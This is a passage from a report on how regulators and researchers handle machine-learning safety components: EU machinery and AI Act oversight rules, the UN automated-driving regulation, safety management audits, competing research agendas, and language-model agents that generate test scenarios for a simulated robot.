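| Car at automation level 3 | A driver who takes over when asked | Draft UN regulation on automated driving |
| Driverless taxi | No driver | Draft UN regulation on automated driving |
| Autonomous forklift truck | A supervisor who can stop it remotely | EU Machinery Regulation |
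| Factory press with a learned safety component | Someone who can oversee the AI and interrupt it | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |

### Self-evolving safety components under EU machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027. It has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can assess many ordinary machines themselves, but an independent organisation must assess these components. If a machine has a learned safety system built in, an independent organisation must assess that system, but not the rest of the machine.

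The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning while in use clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a network that learned from data but stopped changing before sale also qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that it no longer evolves, while a cautious assessor could reply that its behaviour still came from machine learning.

The regulation does not prohibit learning in service. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. For example, if a machine slows when someone approaches, learning might change the distance at which it slows, but never to less than a safe minimum. A conventional limit could enforce that minimum. Without one, the manufacturer would have to show that no future change could be dangerous, and TR 5469 offers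 no method for that at level A1.

Control systems that evolve must also keep the machine within its defined task and space. They must record data about safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. These requirements make mistakes easier to investigate, but they don't show how often the component will fail to detect a person.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklift trucks, the regulation provides for a supervisor who receives information remotely. The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is off. This works for a forklift that stops at a blocked aisle and waits for help, but it does not protect someone the forklift has failed to detect.

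### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI more generally. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. AI used as a safety component counts as high-risk if the product it belongs to falls under certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment. In the text adopted in 2024, these laws include those on machinery, lifts and medical devices.

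Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. This tendency contributed to the Tempe crash, and awareness alone is unlikely to keep a person attentive through months without a failure.

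Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Suppose a network stops a press when it detects a hand near the blade. Nobody could confirm that decision in time, but a supervisor could notice a dirty camera, review false alarms and take the press out of service. This oversight is useful, but the safety function still depends on the network, because a supervisor could not react in time if the network missed the hand.

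The Act requires other evidence, including risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It does not set a SIL or a maximum failure rate.

The Act's definition of AI is much broader than the one in ISO/PAS 8800. Nolte and colleagues worry that any sufficiently complex rule-based program could count as AI. A recital in the Act partly addresses this concern by excluding systems that only carry out rules defined by people. By that reading, a conventional braking rule is not AI, but an expert system such as Elektra's safety bag is harder to classify because it draws conclusions from its rules.

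Cars, trains and aircraft are largely outside Article 14. The Act amends the separate laws for these products so that the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new technical rules for them. A driverless car therefore does not need a human overseer merely because its braking network is a safety component.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. It also proposed postponing the rules for another group of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in road traffic management and in water and energy supply, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

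### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, members of a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation that covers cars without a driver. The official notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the 62 parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13, object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties voted, all in favour, so enough objections to block the regulation are unlikely.

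Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle approved in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members, so Waymo's taxis in the United States will not need the UN approval. These three countries took part in a second vote on a matching set of rules under another agreement. *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that China has prepared a national regulation based on the matching rules but with more detailed provisions. It also reports 93 proposals to amend older regulations to suit automated vehicles.

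The UN regulation covers automation from level 3 upwards, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals, so the driver is a backup only for problems the car has detected, such as the end of the motorway. At higher levels, the regulation does not require anyone on board to take over.

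The regulation applies to the whole driving system, however the manufacturer has built it, and does not set a separate integrity level for AI. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support this with a safety case based on simulation, closed-track tests and driving on real roads, and must show that their simulations are credible. SMIRK's developers would have had to show that the people in their simulator resemble people on a road, including in how they appear to radar.

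This is a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's benchmark, but it is harder to measure. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. One approach is to compare the system with a reference driver, and another is to define how a good driver should behave. If a child runs out from behind a van, the first approach might compare the car's response with that of a reference driver who needs a second to react. The second might require the car to slow down before it reaches the van.

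These approaches can give different results. A car that brakes faster than the model driver could pass the first test even if it approached the van too quickly. The guidance doesn't presume that either approach is better, and it lets manufacturers combine them. That flexibility suits a new technology, but the other countries also accept an approval granted in one, so a lenient authority could affect road safety outside its own country.

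### Auditing the manufacturer

The UN regulation also requires an audited "safety management system", in the same company-wide sense as in the Uber investigation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the system must cover development, production, deployment and monitoring after release.

The draft guidance says an authority should check that the company's safety policy sets out objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving, describes who is responsible for safety and provides evidence of the company's commitment. The authority should also check the competence and training of people who make safety decisions, and the channels through which they share information. Uber's self-driving division in 2018 would probably have failed these checks.

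An audit can establish that a company has a process for finding dangerous behaviour, but that process can still miss some, as Waymo's did with the school-bus fault. Regulators therefore also need the reports that the regulation requires from vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's drafters deliberately relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and these reports than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

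The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already gives the EU its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and it also requires a safety management system. As adopted in 2022, it suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. This is less than a third of the rate for American drivers if they average 30 mph.

To demonstrate this rate from its driving record alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Waymo's record up to June 2026 amounts to about 9 million hours at that speed, spread over many software releases. A new manufacturer will have far less when it applies for approval, so the authority will have to judge most of the claim from simulations, tests and the argument that connects them.

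## Research agendas and the methods still missing

An authority that approves a driverless car largely on the basis of simulations, tests and arguments needs to know how far to trust each, but researchers have not settled this. Three publications set out the research still needed. They identify many of the same gaps but differ on whether engineers should make AI trustworthy enough for a safety function or design systems that depend less on AI.

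### How the three agendas came about

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues drew their list of gaps from published research. They sorted a literature they call "vast and fragmented" by type of AI, type of system and stage of development. Several of their gaps are stages where they found few papers. A shortage of papers is imperfect evidence of a gap, since companies may solve a problem without publishing.

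In a technical report partly funded by DARPA and last revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby start from how engineers justify confidence in conventional critical systems and ask which parts of that reasoning still hold when a component is built with machine learning.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a consensus report by an expert committee. It covers machines that act on the physical world, such as vehicles and medical robots, and reflects what was known at the end of 2024. Like the survey, the committee loosely compares an image classifier's 97% accuracy with an error rate of 10⁻⁹. It concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and lists ten research gaps without ranking them.

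| Subject | Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues | Bloomfield and Rushby | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | No separate item | New methods for AI systems | No separate item |
| Data | Complete and representative data | No separate item | Tools for specifying data, and public benchmarks |
| Training | Control of systematic errors | No separate item | New algorithms, and protection against misleading correlations |
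| Verification | Better generation and sorting of tests | Layered checks at run time | Proofs for larger networks, and tests of whole systems |
| Explainability | "Critical" | No separate item | Methods that need less labour |
| Perception | Part of data and verification | Assured models of the surroundings | Reliable estimates of uncertainty |
| Training tools and computing hardware | Both need work | No separate item | No separate item |

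### Adapting existing AI or designing it for safety

The survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describes two routes to a usable component. In the first, "how things can be done", engineers take the best available AI and add whatever it needs to move from technology class III to class II or I. In the second, "how things should be done", researchers design AI for safety from the start and aim directly for class I.

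SMIRK took the first route, with an open-source detector and an added out-of-distribution check. The survey's examples of the second include random forests that predict collisions and software that controls a platoon of vehicles by formal rules. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can follow and a verifier can analyse. Neither method replaces the deep networks that modern computer vision depends on.

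The ACAS Xu networks meet many of the second route's requirements, partly by accident. They are small enough to verify because aircraft computers have little memory. Nobody has shown that a design built for verification can match an ordinary deep network at recognising pedestrians from camera images, so carmakers can currently take only the adaptation route. Developers on either route have to reconcile frequent retraining with products that may stay in service for 30 years or more.

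### Data that has to serve as a specification

A network learns its behaviour from training data, so the data have to represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly. Developers of ordinary AI often split their data at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. If a dataset contains ten wheelchair users, there is about a one in ten chance that such a split puts none of them in the test set, leaving the developers unable to test how well the network detects wheelchair users. The survey therefore calls for enough rare cases in both the training and test sets.

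The National Academies recommend building the whole process around scenarios. Developers would divide the operational design domain into situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set the required accuracy for each according to the harm an error could cause. They would then specify how much data each situation needs and what has to vary in that data. Ordinary training instead minimises the average error, which can reduce accuracy in rare situations for a small gain in common ones.

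An invented example shows the danger. A detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in normal light and one in 100 against a low sun. If 1% of encounters happen in low sun, it misses about two pedestrians in 10,000 overall. If the same car moves to a place where the share is 10%, the rate becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

or about 11 in 10,000, although the network has not changed.

The committee wants algorithms that keep the risk below a limit for a whole range of such mixtures. It concedes that a single model built this way may be too cautious to perform well, and suggests combining robustness with real-time adaptation. Such adaptation conflicts with TR 5469, which allows learning in use only at level D. The survey describes a compromise in which engineers assess a library of configurations beforehand and the system only switches between them. A car could then have one approved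 model for daylight and another for low sun, but it would need a reliable way to choose the right one.

No catalogue of open-road scenarios will be complete, so the committee also wants each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Collecting data for such a detector is paradoxical, because developers will usually want to train on any unfamiliar object they find, which makes it familiar. They can hold some objects back as a test, but the result is valid only if future unfamiliar objects resemble those held back, and nobody can check that before the system enters service.

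### Errors in training, tools and hardware

A network can also learn misleading correlations from correct data. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Developers can test for such shortcuts by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes, and can add pictures of dogs in snow to the training data. These techniques work only for correlations the developers think of. Methods that learn only causal relationships would be more general, but they often need controlled experiments, which are hard to carry out in safety-critical settings.

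The survey focuses more on the training process. Developers increasingly let software search for the best network design. At Waymo, one such search produced networks that were faster and more accurate than those its engineers had found by trial and error. Safety standards had no requirements for controlling errors in these searches, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found no research proposing any.

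According to the survey, developers train networks on cloud services and graphics processors that nobody has qualified for safety work. Qualifying them would mean showing that their faults cannot enter the product undetected. A bit flip during training could affect every car that receives a copy of the network. Researchers seldom address this problem, and the survey expects industry to solve it. The safe.trAIn project did not examine its tools either.

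The problem of hardware faults in the vehicle is closer to being solved. The survey reports progress on protecting general processors against random faults and interference between programs, but limited support for such protection in specialised AI chips and the software frameworks that run neural networks. Since then, NVIDIA has reported that its vehicle operating system conforms to ASIL D. Engineers have decades of experience with random hardware faults, but that experience helps much less when a network has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature such as snow.

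### Explainability as a safety requirement

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues say that every property of AI that supports a safety case is important, but they call explainability "critical". An engineer who can see why a component gave an output can better understand, verify and audit it. Lawyers need explanations to establish liability after an accident, and European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The survey also cites an argument for choosing models that people can interpret directly over black boxes that need a separate explanation.

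The National Academies committee compares two kinds of method to debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults. One kind shows which parts of an image led to an output, and the other shows which training examples did. The committee wants versions of both that require less human labour.

Explanations are more useful for debugging a network than for showing that the finished network is safe. In debugging, engineers can test whether an explanation was right. If a method highlights the snow behind the bear, they can add new pictures, retrain the network and see whether the mistake disappears. As safety evidence, explanations have two weaknesses. The assessor of safe.trAIn found that the interpretation of its heatmaps depended on the viewer, and even a correct explanation of 1,000 good decisions does not put an upper bound on how often the network will make a bad one.

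An explanation is not always necessary, either. A proved property of an ACAS Xu network holds whether or not anyone understands how its weights produce the result, and a conventional checker can block a dangerous command even if nobody knows the reason for it. Calling explanations "critical" for safety functions in general therefore seems too strong. They matter most for components such as pedestrian detectors, where engineers have neither a proof nor an independent check.

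### Hazards, perception and uncertainty

Bloomfield and Rushby begin their agenda with hazard analysis, because many serious accidents come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. In Tempe, Uber had a reason for each of several decisions, but together they left almost nothing to protect the pedestrian. AI can also add hazards outside the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite researchers who found previously unrecognised hazards in a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and in a face recognition system used in criminal justice.

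Their next item is developing layered guards that check a system while it runs. These guards depend on accurate information about the surroundings, so the third item is assured perception, which they call a "neglected topic". A guard may only need to detect that the car is on a motorway, or that something solid is in its lane. Researchers could therefore aim for a coarse model of the surroundings that deserves strong confidence, and use it alongside a detailed but less reliable one. This is a smaller task than making the main perception system trustworthy in every respect, although the coarse model must still include hazards such as a child at the kerb.

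The last item, research into cognition, language and cooperation, mainly concerns general-purpose AI and is unlikely to help the designer of a braking system soon.

The Academies focus on uncertainty in perception. A component might predict a set of places where a pedestrian could be in three seconds and attach a probability of 99%. The estimate is well calibrated if such sets contain the pedestrian 99 times out of 100. A car that is uncertain what an object 100 metres ahead is can slow down, which also gives its camera a better view. According to the committee, no general method exists for representing or calibrating uncertainty about predictions this complex.

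The shield tested on the taxiing task in 2025 narrows this gap for a much simpler prediction, the position of one vehicle relative to a line. Even perfect calibration at 99% leaves one case in 100 outside the prediction set. If nothing else caught those cases and each was dangerous, the function would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

### Trust in the AI or less need for it

The sharpest disagreement is over how much a safety case may rely on the AI's own reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from "trustworthiness", where the safety case relies fully on a carefully trained and tested AI component, to "dependability", where it relies on guards instead, much as engineers have long done with bought-in software of uncertain origin.

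Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end, because very low failure rates require near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for current AI. The survey also regards conventional checkers as a promising general technique, but most of its research proposals are about improving the AI.

The Academies' committee says that developers must redesign learned components to keep "verified levels of accuracy" throughout their operational domain, but also that these components will never be perfect, so the rest of the system must allow for their errors. These statements are compatible if the verified level can be modest. The committee treats the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of more data, the errors that remain and the cost of catching those errors elsewhere. A detector with a well-supported miss rate of one in 100 may be more useful to a system designer than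 one with high average accuracy and unknown weaknesses.

Which research matters most depends on the hazard. Research on the AI's explainability adds little to safety when a gas sensor can trigger a shutdown. But guards do not remove the need to trust AI when only learned perception can tell a person from a road sign, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves invite researchers who focus on making AI trustworthy to work on perception.

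They remain stricter about what counts as a finished argument, and want a safety case without gaps, in which the conclusion follows from the evidence. They report the safety researcher Philip Koopman's objection that this is impossible for a self-driving car because nobody can fully predict an open world. They reply that developers can state in the argument what they do not know, then monitor it in service or accept it as a remaining risk. This forces developers to admit their uncertainties, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

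### AI agents that write test scenarios

Finding such dangers is one of the purposes of automated testing, and language models have recently made it cheaper. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two small language models on a laptop to look for situations in which a simulated robot fails. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It had learned to do so by trial and reward over 15 million random layouts. The search works as follows:

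1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and drafts four difficult layouts.
2. The other model criticises them, and the first revises them.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that layout. Otherwise, it tries something unlike its recent attempts.

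Hodge and colleagues compared 512 obstacle layouts generated by language models with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot failed and collided more often in the layouts from the language models. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot failed to finish it correctly in 22 of 50 runs and had 89 collisions. Each layout comes with a written description, so engineers can group the failures and look for a common cause. They can then retrain the robot on those cases or add a safeguard, and keep the results as evidence for the safety case.

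The comparison does not show how much of this success came from clever design. The language models usually chose ten movable obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts had fewer on average. The robot had trained with only five movable obstacles, all of the smallest size. Using random layouts with ten movable obstacles and 20 tiles would have made the comparison fairer.

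The models also made mistakes. Some layouts broke the limit of ten obstacles, and some revisions made a difficult layout easy. The worst layout was apparently a revision meant to leave the robot a clear path. It reduced collisions from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of two. The layouts covered less of the room than random ones did, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

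The obstacles do not move, and the robot senses them by simulated lidar, so the experiment does not test whether it can recognise people in camera images. The experiment narrows the gap in methods for finding failures but not in methods for measuring how often they occur, because the language models select difficult layouts regardless of how often a robot would meet them.

Formal verification has also advanced since the Academies' report. The committee cited the image classifier VGG-16 as a network that was hard to verify because of its size, and the winning tool in the 2026 competition overcame that obstacle. But the committee had also warned that size was only part of the problem.

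### Whether the last part will cost the most

The survey warns that the last 20% of the results may take 80% of the effort. Neither figure was measured, so the warning is better read as a claim that the remaining progress will take disproportionate effort.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, demonstrating the safety of a conventional avionics system at level A, the strictest level, typically costs more than developing it. By the rule of 3/*r*, where *r* is the failure rate, each tenfold reduction in *r* requires ten times as much failure-free testing, so demonstrating SIL 4 takes 1,000 times as much testing as demonstrating SIL 1.

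Improving the network can also take much more data. The Academies' committee notes that accuracy often follows a predictable curve as data grows. For example, if ten times as much data halved the error rate, cutting the rate to a tenth would take about 2,000 times as much. Developers can improve on this by collecting data from situations in which the network fails, but they first have to find those situations.

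In a March 2026 policy report, the New Lines Institute argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has "sharply limited" the technology's productive impact and will continue to do so. Waymo's driverless service and its injury record are evidence against the strongest form of that view, although the company's repeated recalls over freeway closures show that the remaining faults can be hard to fix.

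Better tools may make the remaining work easier. Verification that took hours in 2017 now often takes seconds, and a laptop can search for dangerous layouts without an engineer writing each one. These improvements help developers find and correct faults, but they do not reduce how much representative testing a statistical claim requires.
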